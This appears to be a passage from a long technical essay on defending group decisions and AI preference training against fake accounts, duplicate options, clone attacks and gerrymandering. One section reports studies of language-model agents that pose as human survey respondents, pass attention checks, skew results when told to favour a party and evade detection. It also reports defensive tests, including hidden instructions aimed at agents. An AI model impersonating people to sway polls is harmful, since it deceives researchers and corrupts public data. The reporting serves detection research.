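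The organiser needs to know only an upper limit on the share of fake accounts, not which accounts are fake. They can estimate this by carefully checking a random sample.

Group weights make that estimate harder to use. Under equal weights, one fake account that founds a third group has a third of the total weight, which reaches the limit even if it is one account among 1,001. Fakes who join an existing group also reduce the weight of its genuine members. If 50 join the group of 100 in the earlier example, they hold a sixth of the total weight. The formula then gives a threshold of 58.3%, which can be too low. If everyone in the large group wants change and every genuine member of the small group opposes it, the genuine result is a tie, but the fakes can raise support for change to 66.7%. The threshold therefore has to be at least that high.

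### The bias towards the status quo

The supermajority rule has the same effect as adding imaginary votes for the status quo, one for each suspected fake. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) defends giving the status quo a special place. If a council asks residents to choose between three new sites for a hospital, nobody can vote to leave it where it is, because whoever wrote the ballot has already decided that it will move.

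This is a good reason to put the status quo on every ballot, but a weaker one for giving it extra votes, because a minority may need protection from the status quo itself. Suppose equal weights give B half of the decision, and the organiser sets a 60% threshold for change because up to a fifth of the weight may be fake. B can then keep Y if it is the status quo, but needs help from A to get Y if it is the change.

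The rule also lets opponents of change benefit from fake votes. If 20% of votes are fake, opponents can block a proposal that 70% of genuine voters support. The organiser therefore has to judge whether wrongly blocking a change would do less harm than wrongly imposing one.

Low turnout makes the problem worse. Meir and colleagues count everybody, including genuine people who don't vote, and call the fake share σ and the absent share μ. If the absent people might all oppose the change, a rule can meet both requirements only when

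3σ + 2μ < 1

With 10% fakes and 30% absent, this is possible, but change needs 79% of the votes cast. If genuine voters are a random sample of the genuine population, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1, and change needs only 57%. This is the original one-third limit on fakes, applied to votes cast.

The assumption about absent people matters a lot in practice. Meir and colleagues mention a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of eligible people took part. At that turnout, no rule can meet both requirements in the worst case, even with no fakes. A rule might meet both if the voters were a random sample, but people who turn out for a budget vote rarely are. Letting absent people delegate their votes to someone with similar views can help, but the organiser then also has to verify the people who delegate.

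### Capping each account's effect

A supermajority suits a yes-or-no decision, but other systems have to score thousands of posts or answers, most of which only a few people have rated. If no honest person has rated an item, an attacker can determine both its average and its median with a single fake account.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, propose that removing any one voter should change each score by at most L, a limit that the designer chooses. One of their tools is a modified median, which picks the score z that minimises

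z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θ_i|

where θ_i is the score from voter i. The sum alone gives the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards zero, so it takes several voters to move it far.

With L = 0.1, one fake account that gives a post a score of 100 raises its result only to 0.1. If 30 honest voters each give a post a score of 2, its result is 2. If 15 fake accounts then each give it −10, the result falls to 1.5, whereas the ordinary average would fall to −2.

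The cap applies to each account, so F fake accounts can still move a score by up to F × L. The cap slows an attacker but doesn't stop one who can easily create many accounts. Lowering L gives more protection but also limits small groups of honest voters. Five genuine members of a minority can raise a post's score to at most 0.5, however highly they rate it.

Allouah and colleagues' full method, called Mehestan, also adjusts for people who use rating scales differently. Once enough people have voted, it recovers a preference that everybody shares. They conjecture that no method with this kind of cap can do the same for a preference that only a majority shares.

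### Identity checks and personhood credentials

All these defences work better when there are few fakes, so the organiser still benefits from the kind of trusted authority Douceur described. Research platforms vary widely in how they check participants, and *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* says that most require only minimal proof that a participant is human.

A personhood credential is meant to provide that proof without revealing a person's name. An issuer, such as a government office, gives each person one credential. The holder's device then creates a different pseudonym for each website. A website can recognise a second registration by the same person, but two websites can't match their records.

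Such credentials exist but are far from universal. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, issues one after scanning a person's irises. It opened in the United States in 2025, but regulators in several other countries have restricted its collection of biometric data. A 2024 EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These wallets let people prove a fact such as their age without showing a whole document, but proof of age doesn't by itself show that a person has only one account.

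A credential system is only as reliable as its issuers. If a website accepts credentials from two issuers, one person may be able to open two accounts, and a corrupt issuer can invent people. Holders can also sell or lend their credentials. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 eligible people vote. A buyer who votes with 500 of the unused credentials then controls a third of the 1,500 votes cast, enough to defeat the supermajority rule.

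Proof of personhood also wouldn't remove every bogus respondent. According to the Association for Psychological Science, one investigation found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money. They could pass a check that only tests whether a respondent is a real person.

An identity check also doesn't show who wrote the answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific, a recruitment platform that advertises ID-checked participants. On a page with an open-ended question, 45% of participants copied or pasted text. Some may have had innocent reasons, but someone using a chatbot would also copy the question into it or paste its answer back.

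### Language models as survey respondents

AI makes it easier to give each fake account a believable personality. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that reads a survey, answers as an invented person and remembers its earlier answers. It types one key at a time, with occasional mistakes. Using OpenAI's o4-mini model, it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It also declined 97.7% of tasks meant to expose a machine's unusual abilities, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

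Westwood then told the agent to favour one party. The Republican share on a question about the 2028 presidential election rose from 38% to 97% or fell to 1%, depending on which party the agent was told to favour. Like a person who joins the rival group, the agent often claimed one party while answering for the other. It reported much the same mix of party affiliations as before, so weighting the sample by party wouldn't have corrected the result.

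He also calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, whose samples averaged about 1,600 people. If the fakes claimed scarce traits and each received a weight of 5, roughly 2 to 11 would be enough.

The main objection to Westwood's study is that it tested the agent's answers, not its ability to get into a real poll. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that an attacker would also need to open accounts, build up a credible history and avoid fraud checks that compare behaviour across many surveys. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code. The journal that published his paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, but their objection about access is reasonable. Westwood himself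 says that attackers would need accounts and invitations, and that polls which recruit by postal address are probably immune.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents answering surveys on real platforms. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents, then kept the five that caught agents but few humans. These included checking typing patterns and placing instructions in transparent text that a person wouldn't see.

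| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The platform samples were small, at 76 to 205 people each, and some of those who failed may have been humans who broke the rules, but the differences are large enough that the choice of platform matters. The failures also affected the results on MTurk, where respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the people tested in person did. Most of that gap disappeared once Zhang and colleagues removed the suspected agents.

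The owners of these agents probably don't work for a faction. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes them as people trying to earn a few dollars without doing the work. In real surveys, the agents are more like careless respondents than a coordinated block of votes, but an organiser can't assume their errors cancel out.

The five tests caught every agent whose designer hadn't seen them, except for some that had human help. An agent whose designer knew the tests was never caught, though it skipped one of the five to avoid breaking a web browser's terms of use. Running this agent cost $6.23 per survey, and participants received only $1, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would use it to make money.

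That does little to protect a poll from a faction, which doesn't need to make a profit. Running the 52 respondents in Westwood's highest estimate would cost about $324 at $6.23 each, plus the price of the accounts. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly so that nobody can design an agent to pass them.

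## Stopping duplicate options and messages from gaining weight

A person with one verified account can still add five versions of the same proposal to a ballot, or post one argument in 20 different wordings. Under some rules, this changes the result as effectively as fake voters would.

### How a duplicate changes a vote

The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. In the 60/40 example, X gets 60 points and Y gets 40. Now suppose B adds Y', a slightly worse version of Y that everyone ranks just below Y.

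| Voters | Ranking | Points for X | Points for Y | Points for Y' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | X, Y, Y' | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | Y, Y', X | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

Y wins, although 60 of the 100 voters still prefer X to Y. All 100 voters give Y an extra point for ranking above Y', but only 60 give X an extra point. A smaller faction needs more decoys, so if only ten of the voters supported Y, it would take nine decoys for Y to win.

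The decoys have to be worse than Y. If Y' were an exact copy and voters ranked the two in random order, Y and Y' would get about 90 points each and X would still win with 120.

Plurality voting, in which each person votes for one option, has the opposite fault, because similar options split their supporters' votes. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Oregon's 1934 election for governor. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. Together they won nearly 60% of the vote, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, won the election with more votes than either. Under plurality, a faction can therefore gain by adding a copy of its opponent's option. The economist Nicolaus Tideman recalled winning a school election after he nominated his opponent's best friend.

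### Independence of clones

In 1987, Tideman defined a set of clones as options that every voter ranks consecutively. Y and Y' are clones because nobody ranks X between them. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether an option outside the set wins, or whether some member of the set wins.

Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. It accepts the majority results from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any result that would create a cycle, such as X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. The winner is the option that loses none of the accepted comparisons. In the example, X beats both Y and Y' by 60 to 40, so X wins with or without the decoy.

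The Schulze method compares chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and an option wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. No chain leads from Y or Y' back to X, so the method also chooses X.

### Which clone wins

A rule can be independent of clones and still choose the wrong member of a set. Suppose one party has two candidates, P1 and P2, and 12 people vote:

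| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | P1, P2, Q, R |
| 2 | P2, P1, Q, R |
| 4 | Q, R, P2, P1 |
| 3 | R, P2, P1, Q |

Under plurality, Q wins with four votes, but P1 would win with five if P2 withdrew. The single transferable vote fixes this by repeatedly eliminating the option with the fewest first preferences and passing those votes to each voter's next choice. Here it eliminates P2 and then R, and P1 beats Q eight to four. P1 also wins if P2 never runs.

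However, nine of the 12 voters prefer P2 to P1. The party wins the seat with either candidate, but most voters get the party member they like less. The same can happen when an organisation votes on drafts of its principles. Adding a near-duplicate draft can change which wording wins, even if it can't make a rival draft win.

Composition consistency, a stronger property that Laffond, Lainé and Laslier introduced in 1996, rules this out. It requires a voting rule to give the same result as a two-stage vote that first treats each set of clones as a single option, then applies the rule again within the winning set. In the example, the party wins the first stage and P2 wins the second by nine to three. The single transferable vote elects P1 instead, so it is not composition-consistent.

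Berker and colleagues prove that every composition-consistent rule is independent of clones, but they find that most well-known clone-independent rules are not composition-consistent. The Schulze method picks P2 here, but it fails in another of their examples, where voters prefer one clone to another by eight to seven. The chains between these clones that pass through other candidates are stronger than this narrow victory and equally strong in both directions, so the two clones tie.

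For ranked pairs, the answer depends on how the organiser breaks ties between equal margins:

| Rule | Independent of clones | Composition-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No |
| Borda | No | No |
| Single transferable vote | Yes | No |
| Schulze | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs, accepting a winner under any tie-breaking order | No | No |
| Ranked pairs, with one fixed voter's ranking as the tie-breaker | Yes | Yes |
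| Ranked pairs, accepting a winner under any voter's ranking as the tie-breaker | Yes | No |

The version with one fixed voter gives that person more power than everyone else. Berker and colleagues offer an alternative that converts any rule that treats options alike into a composition-consistent one. It finds all sets of clones, including sets within sets, and applies the original rule to the largest sets first, then within the winning set. If the original rule treats voters equally, so does the converted one.

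When applied to Borda, the conversion treats Y and Y' as one option in the first stage, and X wins by 60 to 40. But one supporter of Y can remove this protection by ranking X between Y and Y'. Y and Y' are then no longer clones, so the conversion changes nothing and Y wins under ordinary Borda by 140 points to 121. Ranked pairs still chooses X, because a majority prefers X to both Y and Y'.

Composition consistency is harder to achieve when the result must be a full ranking, as on a leaderboard of AI models. Berker and colleagues prove that no ranking rule can satisfy it in every case while treating all voters equally, although an odd number of voters avoids the problem.

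### Whether candidates can see that they are safe

Candidates may withdraw for fear of splitting the vote even when the voting rule prevents vote splitting. Berker and colleagues model candidates who decide whether to run and prefer a winner as similar to themselves as possible. Similarity depends on the size of the smallest set of clones that contains both candidates. Under any rule that is independent of clones, running is at least as good for a candidate as withdrawing, whatever the others do.

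But a candidate may have to work through many cases to see this. In the 12-voter example under the single transferable vote, P1 might mistakenly conclude that withdrawing is safer by comparing outcomes that depend on different choices by Q. Running could put R in office if Q withdraws, while withdrawing could put P2 in office, and P1 prefers P2 to R.

The two-stage process removes this confusion because the organiser settles which party wins before asking P1 and P2 whether they are running. The worst outcome for P1 from running is then that P2 wins, which is also the best outcome from withdrawing, so running is what economists call an obviously dominant strategy. Berker and colleagues suggest that the lack of this obvious protection may help explain why major US parties still hold primaries before the few elections that use the single transferable vote.

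### Why RLHF behaves like Borda

In RLHF, the options are the model's answers. Developers usually generate these with language models, which can easily produce many similar ones. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that the standard way to fit a reward model, with a small penalty on large rewards, puts answers in order of their average win rate. With m answers, the average win rate of answer x is

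(1/m) Σ_y p(x ≻ y)

where p(x ≻ y) is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer x to y, and an answer counts as winning half the time against itself. This is the Borda count in another form.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard estimate is therefore open to cloning. Their proof uses three abstract answers and three types of rater. They later gave the same pattern of preferences a concrete form, with descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food:

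| Share of raters | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

In the proof, each rater picks their favourite over their second choice 91% of the time and over their last choice 99% of the time. An exact copy of the food answer then changes the winner:

| Answer | Average win rate | Average win rate after copying food |
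|---|---|---|
| Romance | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| Art | 50.0% | 53.5% |
| Food | 47.0% | 47.8% |

Duplicating food helps art most, because art beats food 64% of the time and is now compared with it twice. Romance loses to food more often than not. Someone who wants the model to write about art could therefore flood the dataset with restaurant descriptions.

### Giving similar answers less weight

A developer can merge exact copies before training, but this misses answers that differ by a single adjective. Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for robustness to approximate clones. For any limit on reward changes, however small, there must be some distance such that adding an answer within that distance of an existing one changes no reward by more than the limit. The two near-copies must also get almost the same reward.

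Their method measures distance between answers numerically, for example by converting each text into a list of numbers (an embedding). It then weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In the fitting step, each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. The resulting rewards follow the weighted average win rate

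Σ_y w(y) × p(x ≻ y)

If romance, art and food each start with a third of the weight, the food answer and its copy share food's third. The win rates stay at 53%, 50% and 47%, and romance still wins.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted estimate is robust to approximate clones. When the answers are evenly spread, it gives the same result as the standard estimate.

They tested both estimates on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, then played the three types of rater in the proportions above. It was instructed, for example, to really like food and be very uninterested in art. They built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. One drew its topics equally from romance, art and food. The other added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which raised the share of food-related answers from a third to a half.

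With the standard estimate, adding restaurants changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art, but with the weighted estimate, the rewards barely changed and romance stayed on top. These results are averages over 20 training runs, so chance in the training is unlikely to explain them.

The experiment shows that the failure can occur outside the proof, but it doesn't show how often. The researchers chose preferences that they already knew would cause it, and one language model played every rater. They acknowledge that ordinary answers to the prompt might not divide neatly into topics. Their proof also assumes many comparisons between every pair of answers, while in practice each answer may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar answers first, although some of the groups could be near-copies of each other.

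The guarantee also doesn't cover the decoy from the Borda example, because it assumes that raters value similar answers almost equally. Suppose X has half the weight, and Y and Y' have a quarter each. If everyone prefers Y to Y', the weighted average win rate is 55% for X and 57.5% for Y, so the decoy still puts Y ahead. A developer can reduce this risk by checking for answers that are worded like another answer but are much less popular.

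### Weighting messages in a feed

A similar problem occurs on social media, where a campaign can make an opinion look popular by posting many versions of it. If a feed picks posts at random, each with an equal chance, every new version makes the campaign more visible.

The weights that Procaccia and colleagues use don't suit this purpose well. Their example has three answers at corners of a square with sides of length 1. One answer has 37.5% of the weight. When they add a near-copy 0.1 away from it, the copy gets 39.5% and the original falls to 2.5%. This matters little for training a reward model, because the pair's total weight rises only to 42%. In a feed, where weight determines what people see, the original would almost disappear.

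Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise the method on these grounds and propose conditions that a better one should meet. A follow-up by Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extends the approach to any measure of distance between posts and gives more precise versions of the conditions:

- Positivity: every post has some chance of appearing.
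- Symmetry: posts whose distances to the others follow the same pattern get equal weight.
- Clone fairness: posts that are close together get similar weights.
- Continuity: small changes to the posts cause only small changes in the weights.
- Locality: adding near-copies of one post hardly affects posts that are more than a chosen distance away.

A single cut-off for what counts as a duplicate would violate continuity, because moving a post slightly across it would suddenly change the post's weight. Berriaud and colleagues avoid this by averaging over many cut-offs. For each cut-off r from 0 to a maximum α, they link every pair of posts within distance r. Linked posts form a class if they have the same links to all other posts. Every class gets the same weight, split equally among its members. A post's final weight is its average over all the cut-offs.

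Suppose a feed has one post for X and one for Y, which are far apart, and α is 1. A campaign adds a copy of Y's post at a distance of 0.1. For cut-offs below 0.1, there are no links, so each of the three posts gets a third of the weight. For cut-offs above 0.1, the two posts for Y form one class and get a quarter each. Together their average weight is

0.1 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 51.7%

The table shows what happens with more copies, and with copies that differ more from one another.

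| Posts for Y | Y's share, equal weight per post | Y's share, posts 0.1 apart | Y's share, posts 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| 21 | 95.5% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 55.0% | 75.0% |

However many copies the campaign makes, its share never exceeds 55% if they are 0.1 apart, or 75% if they are 0.5 apart.

Berriaud and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. Suppose a feed starts with n posts, and a campaign adds variants within distance ρ of a target post. If every cut-off counts equally, the campaign's total share is at most the original share of all posts within α of the target, including the target itself, plus

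2n² × ρ/α

The number of variants doesn't appear in the limit, but the limit is too loose to constrain most realistic campaigns. With 30 posts, the second term alone exceeds 100% unless ρ is less than α/1,800.

Their simulations are more encouraging. They represented posts as points on a plane and added 20 variants of one post to a feed of 26. With equal weights, the variants filled nearly half of the feed. With the new weights, the variants' share was about that of a few independent posts. In other simulated feeds, the share levelled off as the number of variants grew, at a level roughly proportional to ρ/α. They haven't yet tested the method on real posts.

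People whose posts lose visibility may want to know which other posts caused it. Removing the others one at a time and measuring how much weight the post regains can give misleading answers. Berriaud and colleagues prove that under every weighting of linked posts that satisfies symmetry and locality, removing one post sometimes lowers another's weight. They instead measure how much weight a post would lose if someone added another copy of its neighbour. This could help a platform answer complaints, but it is harder to explain to a user than the effect of removing a post.

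### Who decides what is similar

The measure of similarity can matter more than the weighting formula. Suppose a town debates a wind farm in 12 posts. Eight posts support X, all citing cost. Four support Y, two citing noise and two citing wildlife.

| What makes posts duplicates | Y's share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weight per post) | 33% |
| The same conclusion | 50% |
| The same argument | 67% |

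Whoever chooses the measure can double Y's visibility without changing any posts. Berriaud and colleagues leave the choice open but say it should be transparent and agreed on.

Transparency also helps attackers, who can space their messages just far enough apart to avoid the discount. In the feed with one post each for X and Y, copies at least 1 apart get no discount. A higher α would discount them. If α were 5 and X's post were more than 5 away from Y's posts, copies 0.5 apart could give Y at most 55%, instead of 75%. But it would also discount more posts that make different points. Berriaud and colleagues suggest estimating how different two messages can be before they stop reinforcing each other, then choosing α to protect against variants up to that distance.

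Generative AI makes it easy to reword a message without changing its meaning. A measure based on text alone may miss such variants, so Berriaud and colleagues suggest building on measures researchers use to detect coordinated accounts, such as whether the accounts share the same links or post at the same times.

An attacker can also exploit the discount by copying an opponent. If someone adds 20 near-copies of X's post, each 0.1 from the others, X's original falls from 50% of the feed to 2.6%. With equal weight per post, it would get 4.5%. This does little harm if the copies make the same point, but a measure based on wording may treat a post as a near-copy even if it adds the word "not". Positivity keeps the original's chance above zero but sets no useful minimum.

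### Why people are different from options

Discounting duplicate options is usually safe because a second copy of Y adds no information about how many people prefer Y to X. If the 60/40 vote is accurate, it stays accurate however many versions of Y are on the ballot. But a second person who supports Y does add information, even if their answers are identical to someone else's.

Applying the same discount to people would erase this information. If the organiser treated all supporters of X as duplicates of one another, and likewise all supporters of Y, the two sides would have equal weight whatever their size. As with equal group weights, a side could then gain weight by splitting. One supporter of Y could form a third class just by giving unusual enough answers to other questions.

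Identical answers can also come from one person's fake accounts, but identity checks should catch those. Whether real people reached their view independently doesn't matter much. If they all heard the same argument, their agreement is weaker evidence that the argument is true, but each of them still has to live with the decision. Giving less weight to supporters who tend to agree with each other therefore needs a separate justification, discussed in the section on inferring groups from behaviour.

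A social media post is hard to classify because it is both a message and a sign that somebody holds a view. The simulated feed with the 20 variants also contained six similar posts that represented independent users, and the method discounted those too. Berriaud and colleagues accept this as unavoidable when the measure can't distinguish genuine agreement from a campaign. A platform could reduce the harm by showing one version of a message with the number of verified people who support it, so that duplicates don't fill the feed but supporters still count.

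In RLHF, the weighted estimate discounts only answers directly, but this also reduces the influence of the raters who compare them. If two answers each have a tenth of the usual weight, a rater's comparison between them counts for only a hundredth as much. This is harmless if developers assign answers to raters at random. In some datasets, however, raters choose their own topics. Procaccia and colleagues cite Anthropic, where crowdworkers could talk to the model about anything. If a developer applied the weights across such a dataset, people who asked about common topics would lose influence, and a faction could gain some by asking about obscure ones. Rescaling the weights so that each rater's comparisons have the same total would prevent this, but it would also restore some of the weight of duplicated answers.

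## Drawing the boundaries between groups

The result can depend on who drew the lines between groups, even when every participant is real, honest and correctly labelled. In electoral districts, this is called gerrymandering. An organiser, or anyone who successfully lobbies one, can regroup all participants, whereas a faction that splits itself can regroup only its own members.

### Winning through majorities and through group size

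Suppose an organiser divides the 100 participants into five groups of 20, and each group casts a single vote for the answer that most of its members support. If every group contains eight supporters of Y, X wins all five. If the groups contain 11, 11, 11, 4 and 3 supporters of Y, Y wins three groups and therefore the decision, although only 40% of participants support it in both cases.

*Measuring Political Gerrymandering* (2018) describes the two techniques involved. Packing concentrates opponents in a few groups, where they win by far more than they need. Cracking spreads the rest thinly across the other groups, so that they lose there. Here, the organiser packs 33 supporters of X into two groups and cracks the other 27 across three groups, nine in each.

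The organiser can also change the result by drawing groups of different sizes. Suppose all groups have equal weight, and each splits its weight between the options in proportion to its members' support. If the organiser keeps A's 60 members in one group and divides B's 40 into four groups of ten, Y gets 80%. If the organiser keeps B together and divides A into four groups of 15, Y gets 20%.

| Supporters of Y in each group | Groups won by Y | Y's share when equal groups pass on support in proportion |
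|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 in all five | 0 of 5 | 40% |
| 11, 11, 11, 4 and 3 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 40% |
| 0 of 60, and 10 of 10 in the other four | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 40 of 40, and 0 of 15 in the other four | 1 of 5 | 20% |

Neither method works when groups are equal in size and pass on support in proportion. If five groups of 20 contain y₁ to y₅ supporters of Y, Y's share is

(1/5) × (y₁/20 + … + y₅/20) = (y₁ + … + y₅)/100 = 40%

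The boundaries drop out of the formula, but so does any extra weight for B, because this is the same as headcount weighting.

AI researchers have used both vulnerable designs. Liu and colleagues kept only each group's majority answer, and Srewa and colleagues tested weighting countries equally.

### How far boundaries can go

Under winner-take-all, a faction needs just over a quarter of all votes to win most of the groups, if it has just over half of the votes in just over half of the groups. Benadè, Ho-Nguyen and Hooker (2021), in *Political Districting without Geography*, show more generally that a minority with a share β of the voters can win almost 2β of the groups. For example, it can win eight of ten groups with 41% of the vote.

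A faction can get close to the one-quarter limit only when there are many groups. With five groups of 20, it needs 33 of the 100 people to win three groups. A faction with 26% of the vote can win a majority of groups only if there are at least 27 of them. If groups then combine into larger winner-take-all blocks, the limit drops to an eighth.

Group size has no such limit. If the organiser makes each member of B a separate group and keeps A together, Y gets 40/41 of the weight, or 98%. Capping the differences in group size reduces this effect. If the largest group has at most r times as many members as the smallest, the organiser can multiply Y's odds by at most r. Y then gets at most 42% of the weight when r is 1.1, and 57% when r is 2.

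District boundaries have had large effects in real elections. In Pennsylvania in 2012, Democrats won 51% of the vote but only five of 18 seats in the US House of Representatives, according to Pegden, Procaccia and Yu (2017) in *A partisan districting protocol with provably nonpartisan outcomes*. Landau and Su (2014), in *Fair Division and Redistricting*, give the example of Texas, where Republicans redrew the districts after taking control of the legislature in 2002. The state's House delegation went from 15 Republicans and 17 Democrats to 22 Republicans and 10 Democrats.

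Geography can also make a fair-looking result impossible. Benadè and colleagues note that about 30% of Massachusetts voters are Republican but are spread so evenly that no lawful map can include a district their party would win.

### Choosing categories instead of maps

An organiser who groups people by traits makes the same kind of choice without a map. Suppose the organiser knows each participant's age and whether they are religious:

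| Supporters of Y | Religious | Not religious |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 2 of 5 | 14 of 15 |
| 30 and over | 0 of 15 | 24 of 65 |

Under equal group weights, the result depends on which traits the organiser uses and how finely they cut them.

| Groups | Y's share |
|---|---|
| Religious and not religious | 29% |
| Five age bands of 20 people | 40% |
| Four combinations of age and religion | 43% |
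| Under 30, and 30 and over | 55% |
| Two age bands under 30, and one for 30 and over | 63% |

The rows with extra age bands assume that support for Y is the same in every band under 30, and the same in every band from 30 up. Each of these groupings could look reasonable on a form. An organiser who knows how age and religion relate to the question can choose the one that gives the result they want.

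The category "other" can matter just as much. Suppose A's 60 members share one religion, while B's 40 belong to four small religions with ten members each. If the form lists all five religions, Y gets 80%. If it combines the four small ones as "other", Y gets 50%. If the organiser drops "other" from the analysis because its members have little in common, Y gets nothing.

Treating intersections, such as young religious people, as separate groups keeps smaller groups from being hidden inside broad categories, but the number of groups grows quickly as traits are added. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 intersections. A dataset with 1,394 raters, like the one Sana and colleagues used, would have an average of fewer than 1.4 raters in each. Weighting the groups equally would then give some individuals as much influence as whole groups.

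Maximin also depends on how the groups are drawn. With A and B as the groups, the model answers Y half of the time. If the organiser groups people by a trait unrelated to the question, every group is split 60/40 in favour of X. Each group's average utility is then highest when the model always answers X, so B gets nothing under a rule meant to protect the worst-off group.

### Guarantees for many subgroups at once

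A similar problem in machine learning is called "fairness gerrymandering". Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided evenly by race and gender, and a program that approves only Black men and white women. The program approves half of each gender and half of each race, so checking race or gender alone reveals no disparity, even though every Black woman and every white man is rejected.

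They don't demand equal treatment for every possible subgroup, because any program that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. Instead, they cover all the subgroups that a chosen family of simple rules can define from protected traits. For equal approval rates, they measure a violation as

(subgroup's share of the population) × (gap between its approval rate and the overall rate)

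In the example, Black women are 25% of the population and have a gap of 0.5, so their score is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. A subgroup with the same gap but 1% of the population scores 0.005. This is below a tolerance of 0.01, so the program could reject every member of that subgroup and still meet the tolerance.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst violation can be computationally hard, but that ordinary machine-learning methods can often find violations in practice. To train a fairer program, they set up a game between a learner that reduces errors and an auditor that looks for the subgroup with the largest violation. On a dataset about communities and crime, the method worked for subgroups defined by 18 traits. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments found that common fairness methods often pass checks on single traits but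 fail on combinations of traits.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) applies this approach to training from human comparisons. Its method learns from one comparison per user and serves different mixtures of answers to different groups. The groups may overlap, and a person in several groups gets a blend of those groups' mixtures. The paper measures each group's result by its distortion, which is the average utility of the best single mixture for that group divided by the average utility its members get. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would with its best single mixture.

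With enough data, the method guarantees every listed group a distortion of at most

(λ/2) × (e^λ + 1)/(e^λ − 1)

where λ measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. The limit is 1.08 at λ = 1 and 2.07 at λ = 4. It keeps growing as choices become more reliable, because someone who always picks their favourite reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give every time, its distortion approaches 1 for any fixed λ.

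The first test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a standard method that serves everyone the same mixture. But serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, so the gain over no training was small. In a second test, a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?". The new method scored 1.07, the standard method 1.36 and random answers 1.74.

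Adding groups takes little extra data, because the amount required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups need more. Leaving a group out is a bigger problem, because the guarantee covers only groups that the developer listed in advance. In the coffee test, the researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data.

The method also relies on giving different people different answers. If A and B must share one answer policy, improving B's result worsens A's, however many groups the method lists. At least one of them then gets no more than half of its best possible utility.

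### Independent line-drawing

The most direct defence is to take the decision about boundaries away from anyone who benefits from it. Landau and Su report that 11 US states were using bipartisan or independent commissions to draw districts by 2014. Pegden and colleagues point out that this defence requires a reliable way to identify independent people.

Making a commission independent also doesn't settle what it should aim for. If a state's voters split 60/40 and the two groups are evenly mixed across the state, the majority will win every compact district, even if the commission is honest.

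This defence also works well for traits. An organiser can use categories that a national statistics office set for other purposes. But those categories may be too broad for the question, and the organiser still has to choose which official classification to use.

### Comparison with neutral maps

*Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) notes that critics no longer consider shape measures sufficient for detecting gerrymanders, and a map with regular shapes can be as biased as one with odd shapes. The main alternative is to generate many maps without partisan data and check whether the proposed map is an outlier among them.

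*Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* (2026) calls ReCom the leading algorithm for sampling district maps. ReCom repeatedly merges two neighbouring districts and splits the combined area along a new random line that keeps the two populations balanced. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) ran ReCom for a million steps per sample and kept every tenth map, which gave 100,000 maps to compare.

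The five groups of 20 show how the comparison works. If the organiser assigns people to groups at random, Y wins:

| Groups won by Y | Share of random partitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.8% |
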